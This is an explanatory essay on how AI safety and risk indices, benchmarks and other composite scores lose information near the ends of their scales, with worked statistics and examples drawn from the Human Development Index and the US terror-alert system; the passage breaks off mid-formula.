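# How to keep AI risk and safety indices informative near the ends of their scales

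## What AI safety indices measure and how their readings stop being informative

An AI safety index is a published score, grade or symbolic reading that sums up how safely AI companies or AI models behave, or how much danger AI poses. Universities, nonprofits and testing firms publish them for people who won't read hundreds of pages of evidence, such as policymakers, journalists and customers. These indices are new. The Foundation Model Transparency Index dates from October 2023, and the AI Safety Clock and the AI Safety Index from autumn 2024.

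Most AI safety indices are composite indices, which combine several indicators into one number or grade. An indicator is a single thing that the publisher measures or judges, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models.

An index usually has a highest possible score, called the ceiling, and a lowest, called the floor. If a company at the ceiling improves or one at the floor gets worse, its score does not change. Headroom is the distance between a limit and the current score closest to it. If the ceiling is 100 and the best company scores 95, there are five points of headroom at the top. An index is saturated when scores are so close to a limit that readers can no longer tell the top or bottom cases apart.

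Lower scores are better on some indices, including the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own safety tests. In its test of help with chemical weapons, a single attempt to get around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time. A safer successor could therefore lower the score by at most 1.4 points, though a less safe one could raise it by up to 98.6.

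Two editions of an index are comparable if the same evidence would get the same reading in both. Keeping an index comparable over time conflicts with keeping headroom on its scale. If a publisher whose scale has run out of room adds harder questions or moves the ends of the scale, an 80 this year no longer means what an 80 meant last year. Leaving the index unchanged keeps its editions comparable, but the readings may stop changing.

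### Four kinds of index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Existential Safety (how well a company has prepared for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities). The experts then gave each company a letter grade for each domain they covered, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points).

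*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist, which leaves less to judgement. It scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as how much energy the final training run used. Each satisfactory disclosure earns one point, so scores can range from 0 to 100. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The score measures only disclosure, so a company that fully disclosed alarming practices could still score 100.

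The Artificial Analysis Safety Index scores models instead of companies and doesn't use a panel. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched it on 1 December 2026 with the article *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index draws on five sets of test requests, some harmful and some harmless. The firm measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, then averages the two, giving more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index runs from 0 to 100, and a model would reach 100 only by refusing every harmful request and answering every harmless one.

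The *AI Safety Clock*, published by the Swiss business school IMD, is meant to show how close the world is to uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight and could do great harm. It does not score companies or models. The team follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, tracks how sophisticated and autonomous AI systems are, how far they can act on the physical world and how regulation responds, and combines these data with expert judgement. IMD defines midnight as the moment when such a system could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. It moved the hand to 18 minutes to midnight in March 2026 (IMD, 2026). The scale ends at zero minutes on the dangerous side but has no equally natural limit on the safe side, since nobody has defined which time on the clock would represent perfect safety.

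### From evidence to headline number

A publisher turns evidence into a headline number in six steps: it chooses indicators, measures or judges them, normalises them (puts them on a common scale), weights them, combines them and publishes the result. Some publishers merge steps. The Future of Life Institute's experts, for instance, weight the indicators in their heads. Information about an extreme case can be lost at any step, and fixing a later step won't recover it.

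An index can only show differences in what its publisher chose to measure. Artificial Analysis deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. That's a reasonable start, but most serious developers presumably train their models to refuse requests involving such widely condemned harms, so leading models may bunch together there first. Publishers are also limited by the evidence available. The Future of Life Institute can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it, so a company with excellent security gets no credit for it.

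Adding more indicators to an index helps only to a limited extent, because safety tests often overlap in what they measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety tests and found that three factors (how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context) explained most of the differences between models. If two tests measure the same thing and one has saturated, the other may well be close to saturating too.

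**Measuring or judging.** HarmBench is a test of 400 requests for help with cybercrime, misinformation, chemical or biological harm and the like, and the safe response is to refuse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page marks it as saturated. The lab analyses the answers with a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing:

p = σ(θ − z)

Here p is the probability that a model passes an item, θ is the model's ability (in this case, its tendency to respond safely), z is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Usually a mixture of passes and failures pins θ down: the model passes most items up to some difficulty and fails most beyond it. One of the 81 models on the page, however, responded alike to all 400 items. If those were 400 passes, then raising θ always makes the observed record more probable, no matter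 how high θ already is, and there is no finite best estimate. The record fits a fairly safe model and an extraordinarily safe one almost equally well. (With 400 failures the estimate runs off in the other direction.)

Some of that lost room has to do with how testers run the test. The results come from a Stanford project that gives each request to the model directly, whereas the original HarmBench applies 16 kinds of attack to the requests. Direct requests are presumably easier to refuse.

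Expert judges face the same limit, because an expert who has given one company an F has no lower grade for a company that is worse. In a yes-or-no checklist, each question has its own ceiling and floor. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so any company that disclosed this only partly got the same zero as one that disclosed nothing.

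**Normalising.** Suppose one indicator is a percentage and another is a sum of money. Before anyone can average them, they need a common scale. Domínguez-Torreiro, in *Step 4 Normalisation*, a set of training slides for the European Commission, gives the most common formula, called min-max:

I = (X − lower goalpost) / (upper goalpost − lower goalpost)

The goalposts are the values that count as 0 and 1, and where they come from strongly affects what the scores show. In the slides' example, the goalposts are the lowest and highest long-term unemployment rates in the data, 0.5% and 7.7% (Greece). With the scale flipped so that higher is better, Greece scores 0 and a country with a rate of 2.15% scores 0.77. If Greece's rate then climbs to 9%, nothing else changes, and the publisher recalculates the goalposts and scores, the other country rises to 0.81. Greece still scores 0, so the index doesn't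 show that its unemployment got worse.

Ranks and categories preserve even less detail. A company ranks first whether it leads by one point or fifty, and Domínguez-Torreiro notes that readers of the transformed data can no longer identify extreme values.

Once an indicator has saturated, the weight it carries no longer helps distinguish between models at that end of the scale. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, which makes sense given the harms involved. But if the leading models come to refuse nearly every harmful request, the differences between their scores will come from the harmless requests, which count for less. With an invented weight of 0.7 on refusals, for example, a ten-point improvement in answering harmless requests would add only three points to the score.

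A single test can have little effect on an index's overall score. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines HarmBench with four other tests, and the combined benchmark is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, itself one of six domains in the AI Safety Index. If the components at each level were weighted equally, HarmBench would account for 1/270 of a company's overall score. This figure only gives a sense of proportion, because the experts choose their own weights.

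Averages also let gains cancel losses, so someone who reads only the total can miss a decline in one area. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, yet it finished among the top three companies in the 2025 transparency index.

The last loss of information happens at publication and is the easiest to avoid. The Future of Life Institute converts its averages into letter grades, so 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33 all become F. It prints the numbers next to the letters, but it keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a given F was unanimous or an average of quite different opinions.

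### Flat lines and jumps

Suppose a company gets the same reading three editions in a row. There are three quite different ways for that to happen:

- The scale has no room. The company changed, but it was already at the limit.
- The judges did not move. There was room, and the evidence changed, but the panel repeated roughly what it gave last time.
- Nothing changed. The reading is flat because the company's behaviour is.

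These explanations for an unchanged reading look identical from the headline alone, so telling them apart requires checking the steps that produced it. If the underlying measurements changed while the reading stayed at the top or bottom of its scale, the scale is the likely cause, and a harder test or finer grades should reveal the differences. If the evidence changed while the reading was far from either limit, the judges may be the cause. A publisher can check by giving the same evidence to people who haven't seen last year's grade. It is safe to conclude that nothing changed only when the evidence, a finer measurement and fresh judges all indicate no change. More than one explanation can also hold at once. Six of the nine companies got an F for Existential Safety in 2026. Another F for all six next time would be compatible with no progress, progress too small to raise any of their grades,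 or further decline.

Scores can bunch together even when the scale has room to separate them. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the transparency table, with plenty of room on the scale above and below their scores. They guess that big companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an excellent one. When an index can't distinguish the leading cases even though their scores aren't near a limit, the problem is called stagnation, and extending the scale won't fix it.

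A jump in an index score can come from a change in the world or a change in the method. The method includes the formula, the questions, the sources of evidence, the people judging and the list of companies. For example, adding three secretive companies to a transparency index lowers the average even if no other company changes. The average in the transparency index went from 37 to 58 to about 40 over three editions, and each time the team changed how it gathered evidence, what it asked or whom it scored.

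xAI fell from a D to an F in the summer of 2026, in the first edition for which it did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey. The drop probably reflects both worse safety practices and less evidence for the experts to assess, but the grade alone can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner comparison keeps the method constant, either by scoring last year's evidence with this year's method or by using only the questions and companies that both editions share.

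### Two opposite meanings of "anchor"

Anchoring bias is a judge's tendency to stay too close to a starting number, such as last year's reading. It is an obvious concern for the clock, because IMD announces each new setting as a move of so many minutes from the previous one. The clock's experts therefore have the old number in front of them when they choose the new one, though this doesn't show that they are biased.

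People also use "anchor" for two remedies, which test designers call anchor items and survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. "Link items" and "reference cases" are less ambiguous names. Link items are questions or indicators that stay the same in two versions of an index, so that an analyst can connect the scores. A reference case is a fixed case, real or invented, that judges score again in each edition. If the same file on an invented company earned a C last year and earns a D this year, the judges have become stricter.

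Repeating the same indicators in each edition of an index does not ensure that the grading standard stays the same. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which gives it many candidates for link items, the repeated questions used to compare editions. But a C could still become harder to earn, because the seven experts weigh the indicators at their own discretion, one of them was new to the panel, and the evidence sheets gave more context than before on the legal duties companies now face.

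## Testing whether an index has run out of room

A publisher has to check whether the leading cases differ by more than chance would produce, and how much room is left above them (or below them, at the other end). The top score alone isn't enough to judge an index. The five best companies might all have scored about 60 out of 100, which would leave plenty of room above them but little to distinguish them, while an index with a top score of 95 still works if the scores near the top reliably separate the leading companies.

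*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) includes both checks in its definition of saturation for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. If the top models are statistically indistinguishable but could still score higher, the benchmark has only stagnated. It may need more questions or cleaner scoring, or it may need no change because today's models really are alike and later models' scores will differ again.

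### The saturation index

To measure how tightly the top models bunch together, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the gap that chance could produce. A model would score slightly differently on another set of equally hard questions. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and for a model that gets a fraction s of n questions right it is roughly

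SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The rest follows in three steps, where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth-best:

SE_gap = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models, measured in standard errors, and S is the saturation index. If the two models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. S falls to 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and to 0.02 when it is two. The study calls S very low below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that.

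Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands. To keep large benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions, n, with its square root, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20.

Suppose the best model scores 0.98 on such a test and the fifth-best scores 0.95. If we count 20 questions, SE_gap is 0.058, R is 0.52 and the index is 0.76, which is high saturation. If we count all 400, with the same test and the same scores, SE_gap is 0.013, R is 2.3 and the index is 0.005, which is very low saturation.

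Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters across their own data. Counting every question leaves the benchmarks in much the same order (the rank correlation is 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five keeps 48.3% in the same category. The researchers find it reassuring that most moves are between neighbouring categories, but their published case studies are less reassuring. The last column below applies the same formula to those case studies with every question counted.

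| Benchmark | Questions | Index as published | Index with every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

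Three of the five move by two or three categories. The index is reasonable for ranking a set of tests by how close together their top scores are, but poor for judging whether a single test is saturated.

Counting every question also has a drawback. If five models have exactly equal ability and their scores differ only through independent chance errors, the highest score will typically exceed the lowest by about 2.3 standard errors of a single score. That makes R about 1.6 and the index about 0.07, so the formula would usually report low or very low saturation for five equally able models. The square root protects against this mistake but also hides real gaps.

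### Checking the gap directly

A publisher who has the answers to each question can skip the index and test the gap directly. For two models chosen in advance, the usual standard is that R should exceed 1.96, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time. But the first and fifth models were picked because they are the extremes of a group, and extremes lie far apart even when only chance separates them. Tukey's range test, a standard correction for this, raises the threshold for five models to about 2.73. The gap in the worked example has an R of 2.3, which is above 1.96 but below the corrected threshold.

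Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair without this correction. At least one false difference turned up in 19% of the runs, instead of the intended 5%. With six real models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs looked different before correction and three after.

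A paired comparison can also make the test more precise. The formula for SE_gap treats the two models' results as if they came from different sets of questions, but both models answered the same ones. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which removes much of the noise caused by variation in difficulty. In the worked example, the best model fails 8 questions and the fifth-best fails 20. If the 8 are all among the 20, R rises to 3.5 and the gap is convincing even by Tukey's standard. If the two models fail entirely different questions, R stays at 2.3. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them which case applies. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the pairwise differences with their standard errors and correlations, which would let readers judge the gap correctly.

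Publishers can detect smaller differences between models by pairing results, which means comparing the models question by question, and by averaging several answers per question, which reduces the randomness in each model's output. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

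It makes sense to try this before replacing a test, since re-analysing results takes less work than writing new questions. It won't help if the leaders hardly ever fail the test, because that leaves almost nothing to compare.

### What the 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mostly from the reports that major developers publish with new models. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, who wrote the questions and whether the test data were public. Most of the benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning or coding, so the results apply to safety tests only by analogy.

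The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high for 14. The headline figure of "nearly half" depends on the study's settings. Counting every question would lower it. Applying the study's own 95% test for a difference would raise it, because that test corresponds to an index of about 0.02, far below the study's saturation threshold of 0.7.

Benchmarks over five years old were saturated more often (54.5%) than those released in the past two years (42.9%), but that difference alone is not statistically significant. Age and the number of questions both stood out when the researchers fitted all the properties jointly. The result for the number of questions follows partly from the formula for the index, which includes that number. The result for age is consistent with developers gradually optimising for any fixed target, although the study can't show that this is the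 cause.

Expert-written benchmarks stayed informative better than others of similar age. Some, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, could still distinguish between models after years of use. This result is encouraging but tentative because the groups differ in age, and the crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be the oldest.

Hiding the test data made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. A publisher would be safer not counting on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

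### Measuring headroom separately

The saturation index covers only half of the definition it comes from. Akhtar and colleagues estimate a benchmark's ceiling as the highest score any model has reached, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench's leaders scored about 79%, leaving a fifth of the scale unused, yet its saturation index of 0.99 is the highest in the table above. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation. A publisher who wants to know whether its index has run out of room or stagnated needs to report headroom separately.

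*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures headroom and separation for 158 benchmarks, using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. Headroom is mostly one minus the average score, with stronger models weighted more heavily, plus a small allowance for how fast scores are rising. Separation combines the spread of the scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ noticeably. The two measures often diverge. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, gets 0.90 for separation and 0.11 for headroom, while ZeroBench, a set of hard visual puzzles, gets 0.52 for separation and 0.87 for headroom.

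The separation figure needs care because it includes weak models as well as leading ones and doesn't account for the number of questions. It counts two models as different if the gap between their scores exceeds 2% of the range of observed scores. On HumanEval, where Zhu and colleagues had four models, every pair counted as different, but a gap of one problem out of 164 would have been enough.

The highest achievable score may also be lower than 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that examined tasks models kept failing on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and found that many had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If the top scorers all fail the same few questions, someone should check those questions for faults before concluding that there is room to improve.

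Under an older rule in health research, a questionnaire has a ceiling or floor problem if more than 15% of respondents get the highest or lowest possible score. Comuth, Lauridsen and colleagues (2018), in *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*, use a stricter rule that also counts respondents whose scores are within the smallest detectable change of either limit, meaning the smallest change that measurement error can't explain. They studied a questionnaire about satisfaction with blood-thinning treatment, scored from 15 to 75. They had fifty patients in a stable condition fill it in twice, two weeks apart, and used the differences between their answers to estimate the smallest detectable change at 5.89 points. The median score was 69, so a typical patient could improve by at most six points, barely more than the smallest detectable change.

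The publisher of an AI index could find its smallest detectable change by testing unchanged models twice, or by giving judges the same evidence twice. The 15% threshold works better for samples of hundreds of patients than for a handful of companies. With nine companies, two at the top or bottom of the scale are enough to exceed it. The six companies that got an F for Existential Safety in the AI Safety Index put it far above the threshold.

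### Scales with only a few levels

Alert colours, letter grades and yes-or-no questions need a different check. The simplest is to list the levels and cross out those that the judges have never used. A finer one is to compute how much information a reading carries, using Shannon's entropy formula:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of readings at level i, and a level with no readings adds nothing. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A five-level scale carries 2.32 bits when all levels are used equally. If 90% of readings fall at one level and 10% at another, it carries 0.47 bits, about a fifth of the maximum. A question that every company fails carries no information, as happened in the 2025 transparency index with the question about overlap between training data and tests.

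One edition of an index that covers many companies is enough to calculate the shares, but an index that gives a single public reading, such as a clock or an alert level, requires past readings.

### The US colour-coded terror alert

The United States introduced a five-colour terrorism alert in March 2002, running from green (low) through blue (guarded), yellow (elevated) and orange (high) to red (severe). The Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* shows that the government never used green or blue. The national level started at yellow and rose to orange five times, for 93 days in all. It returned to yellow on 9 January 2004 and stayed there until the system ended in April 2011. The government used red only once, for three days in August 2006, and only for flights from the United Kingdom.

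Over those nine years the national level was orange 2.8% of the time and yellow the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.18 bits out of a possible 2.32. The level stayed yellow for the last seven years, so it carried no information during that period.

The alert for domestic flights shows a weakness of the entropy measure. It followed the national level until August 2006, then went to orange and stayed there. It was therefore orange for about 54% of the system's life and yellow for 46%, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits, five times the national figure. Yet travellers heard the same colour every day for almost five years. Entropy measures how evenly a scale's levels are used, regardless of when, so a publisher should also compute it for recent years alone and note the date of the last change.

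The 2009 task force that reviewed the system attributed the constant reading to a level that went up more easily than it came down, rather than to a constant threat, which would have made the reading correct. In findings published by the website Security Debrief, the task force wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways." Officials found it hard to lower an alert, presumably because nobody wants to have done so just before an attack. The task force proposed that any raised alert should lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it, and that the five levels should be cut to three.

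So the scale still had two unused levels below yellow and one above orange that the country as a whole never reached. Adding a sixth colour would have achieved nothing, because extra levels provide no headroom if officials don't dare to use them.

Public confusion was the other reason for replacing it. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records a council member's impression that New York and Washington had been on permanent orange since the 2001 attacks. The chairman replied that most of the country was still on yellow. The system worked better for police forces and other institutions, which had attached detailed plans to each level. But The Washington Times (2011) reported that Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics." Its successor had two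 alert levels. Each alert came with advice on what to do and expired after two weeks unless the department renewed it.

### Warning signs

| Sign | What it points to |
|---|---|
| The leaders' gap is within chance, and they are close to the limit | Saturation: the index needs harder questions or finer grades |
| The leaders' gap is within chance, but they have plenty of room | Stagnation: too few questions, noisy scoring or leaders that really are alike |
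| More than 15% of cases lie within the smallest detectable change of a limit | A ceiling or floor that will hide further change, even if the very top cases still differ |
| The leaders all fail the same few questions | Faulty questions, and a practical ceiling below the official one |
| The verdict changes with the number of models or questions counted | A label that depends on the settings: compare the models question by question |
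| Some levels have never been used | A scale that is shorter than it looks |
| Readings rise readily but seldom fall | A problem with the judges or their rules, which more levels won't fix |

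## Setting the ends of the scale and the spacing between them

Before choosing the ends of a scale, a publisher has to decide whether the scale measures practice, which is how much a company does to keep its models safe, or adequacy, which is whether those efforts are enough for the danger its models now pose. If a company's models become more dangerous while its safety efforts stay the same, its score can hold steady on a practice scale but fall on an adequacy scale.

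Suppose a company has ten people test each new model for two weeks before release, two years in a row. In the first year, its best model helps programmers with small tasks. In the second, its best model works alone for a day and finds unknown flaws in other people's software. The company's practice score stays the same, but its adequacy score should drop because the same testing now covers a smaller share of what could go wrong.

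The practice and adequacy scores can move in opposite directions. In made-up units, a company that does 60 units of safety work when its models require 80 has an adequacy score of 75%. If it raises its work to 70 units while the requirement grows to 140, its practice score rises but its adequacy score falls to 50%.

The main advantage of a practice score is that outsiders can check it. They can record whether a company lets independent testers examine a model before release, for example, without having to estimate how dangerous the model is. Companies also control their own practices, so they can act on the score.

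But most readers of a safety index presumably want to know about adequacy. A policymaker who sees a company's score rise from 60 to 70 will probably conclude that things are getting safer, which may be false. Judging adequacy, however, requires an estimate of danger, and experts disagree widely about how much danger there is. If a panel lowers a company's grade, outsiders can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the panel became more pessimistic.

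The choice also affects whether scores reach the top or the bottom of the scale first. Practice scores tend to rise towards the top as companies adopt the listed measures, while adequacy scores can fall to the bottom if capabilities grow faster than precautions. The indices described earlier fit this pattern, though they are only two cases. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency checklist, which measures practice, and six of nine companies got an F for Existential Safety, which largely measures adequacy.

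Publishing both scores takes more work and gives journalists two numbers to choose between, but it lets readers see when a company has improved yet fallen behind what current models require. It works best if the judges also write down what they think those requirements are, so that readers can compare them with last year's if an adequacy score falls.

### Goalposts taken from the data

For indicators measured in numbers, the ends of the scale are the goalposts in the min-max formula from the first section. With X for the raw value and L and U for the lower and upper goalposts, it is:

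I = (X − L) / (U − L)

Using the lowest and highest values in the current data as goalposts is convenient because the scores always fill the range from 0 to 1, but it makes each company's score depend on its rivals' values.

If the raw values run from 20 to 80, a company at 60 scores (60 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.67. If a rival reaches 100 the next year and nobody else changes, the company at 60 scores (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.50, a quarter less than before.

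Progress that every company shares doesn't show up in the scores. If every company improves by ten points, the range moves from 20–80 to 30–90, and a company that rises from 60 to 70 still scores 0.67. An index that scores companies by their position within this range can't show that an industry is getting safer or more dangerous, however much room its scale seems to have.

Mazziotta and Pareto (2017), in *Measuring Well-Being Over Time*, call a comparison over time relative if the scores depend on the data of the year in question, and absolute if they depend on values that the researcher has fixed. Ranks allow only relative comparisons, and so do z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a case lies above or below that year's average. Min-max scores allow absolute comparisons only if the goalposts, the minimum and maximum values used for scaling, stay the same from year to year.

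India's latest score on the Human Development Index (HDI) shows a small improvement that its rank does not. The index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Makhana Mornings reported in *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) that India rose from 0.699 to 0.700 in 2025, reaching the fixed threshold for the "high human development" category. Its rank stayed at 127th, while Cabo Verde, just ahead of it, had moved from 0.700 to 0.703.

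A publisher that uses fixed goalposts has to decide how to score a company that goes past them. With goalposts of 20 and 80, a company at 100 gets a score of 1.33. The publisher can cap the score at 1, which creates a ceiling, or leave it at 1.33.

Mazziotta and Pareto's own index, which Italy's statistics office uses to measure well-being, takes the second approach. It sets a reference value, such as the average in a base year, to 100. The goalposts, which score 70 and 130, are the reference value minus and plus half the range of all values observed so far. If the reference value is 60 and the observed values run from 20 to 80, the goalposts are 30 and 90, and a company at 80 scores 120. If a company later reaches 100, it scores 140, and the other companies' scores stay the same. Scores aren't capped at 130, so later changes beyond the goalposts remain visible.

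Changing an index's scale doesn't help if the raw measurement itself has a limit. For example, a model can't refuse more than 100% of harmful requests.

### Goalposts also act as weights

Mazziotta and Pareto note that fixed goalposts make scores comparable but leave some indicators more spread out than others, whereas z-scores give every indicator the same spread. With fixed goalposts, an indicator on which companies' scores lie far apart has more influence on the ranking, even if the official weights are equal.

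If an indicator has weight w, one extra unit of its raw value adds w / (U − L) to the overall score, where U − L is the distance between the goalposts. Halving that distance therefore has the same effect on the gaps between companies as doubling the weight.

In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing the ends of the scale for one indicator in the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. The indicator, a measure of natural habitats, originally had a scale running between its theoretical limits of 0 and 1, but every country's value lay between 0.252 and 0.786. When they moved the ends of the scale to those two values and kept the data and official weights the same, some countries rose or fell by four places in the overall ranking.

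Their second example, which is closer to the problem of headroom, comes from the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index. The indicator for the share of businesses that use AI had an upper goalpost of 75%, but the leading country, Denmark, had reached only 24% in the 2022 data and so scored 32 out of 100. Lowering the goalpost to 39%, which would still have left plenty of room above Denmark, would have raised its score on this indicator to about 62 and put Denmark ahead of Finland in first place overall.

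A goalpost far above today's best case protects the index against saturation, but it also shrinks the current differences between countries and reduces the indicator's influence. A publisher can compensate by raising the indicator's weight. If the goalpost rose from 39% to 75%, for instance, the publisher would need to multiply the AI indicator's weight by about 1.9 to keep the same gaps between countries.

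Kelemen and colleagues recommend a simple check: recalculate the ranking with every indicator's goalposts at its observed minimum and maximum. For the digital index, this made 11 changes to the ranking of 27 countries. They also used a computer search to find the goalposts that would reorder the countries most, and with those Belgium fell from 16th to 21st. The search shows how far the ranking could move under unfavourable choices, so it is little help in deciding which ranking is right. In an AI index of nine companies, even one swap near the top could change the headline, and the publisher should disclose when such a swap depends on the choice of goalposts.

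### How the Human Development Index set its limits

The HDI has alternated between observed and fixed goalposts. Its first edition, in 1990, used observed values, so the scale for life expectancy ran from about 42 years to about 78. In 1994 UNDP replaced these with fixed goalposts of 25 and 85 years. It returned to observed maximums when it redesigned the index in 2010 and fixed the goalposts again in 2014.

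Moving the ends of a scale can look like a real change in what it measures. In the 2010 Human Development Index, the lower goalpost for life expectancy was 20 years and the upper one was 83.2, Japan's figure. A country with a life expectancy of 80 scored 0.949 on the health component. With an upper goalpost of 85, the same country scores 0.923. UNDP publishes a recalculated series of past values, which readers should use instead of comparing old reports.

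UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) give the goalposts for the 2025 edition and the reasons for them:

| Indicator | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost | Reason for the upper goalpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | A realistic target for many countries |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | Equivalent to a master's degree in most countries |
| Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 | The projected maximum for 2025 |
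| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Further income should not raise a country's score |

The lower goalpost for life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the 20th century had a lower one, and the lower goalpost for schooling is zero because societies can exist without formal schooling. Setting the goalposts this way is better than using the worst current values, because later values can fall below those.

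Some countries have passed the upper goalposts. Life expectancy exceeded 85 in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino in 2023. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) lists Türkiye at 19.8 expected years of schooling, nearly two years more than the maximum. Nine countries had incomes above $75,000 in 2023.

Unlike the other caps, the income cap is meant to hide further change, because UNDP takes the view that income above $75,000 no longer adds directly to human development. The cap is therefore a judgement about how much income is enough, in an index that otherwise mostly records achievement. The life expectancy goalpost of 85 was only a target, which a few places have reached, and doesn't imply that living longer has no value.

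To see what the cap does, take the formula for the income component. UNDP uses logarithms because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many:

I = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Each doubling of income up to $75,000 adds about 0.105 (ln 2 / ln 750) to the score. A country that goes from $37,500 to $75,000 therefore rises from 0.895 to 1. If its income doubles again, to $150,000, its score stays at 1.

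The cap has also fallen in real terms, at least for the United States. UNDP introduced the $75,000 figure in 2014, when it measured income in 2011 dollars, and has kept it while switching to 2021 dollars. US prices rose by about a fifth between 2011 and 2021. An AI index that includes an amount of money, such as spending on safety research, would face the same problem.

The highest HDI scores are close to the maximum of 1. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex PHDI Table* (2025) puts Iceland first with 0.972, followed by Norway and Switzerland with 0.970. But the index still registers change worldwide. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global figure rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, and called this the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years. The scores could not have shown this slowdown if the goalposts had been taken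 from each year's data.

Publishers of AI indices can follow UNDP in writing down the reason for each goalpost, so that later editors can tell whether it still serves its purpose. For example, UNDP set the goalpost for adult schooling at 15 years because that was the projected maximum for 2025, so it is now due for review. An AI index will need much shorter review periods. If the best company scores 80 and improves by five points a year, it will reach a goalpost of 100 in about four years, or sooner if progress speeds up.

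Deliberately capping an indicator makes sense where further increases stop helping, as with the number of pages in a safety report. A cap on resistance to attacks would be hard to defend, because nobody knows how much resistance is enough.

### Equal steps on the scale, unequal steps in safety

Even if the ends are in the right place, the spacing between them can hide change. When a model goes from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 99.9%, its failures fall tenfold, from ten in every thousand requests to one, but its score rises by only 0.9 points out of 100. A model that goes from 50% to 59% gains ten times as many points, although its failure rate falls only from 50% to 41%.

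A logarithmic scale makes each tenfold reduction in failures count equally. If f is the share of requests on which the model fails, the score is

S = −log₁₀ f

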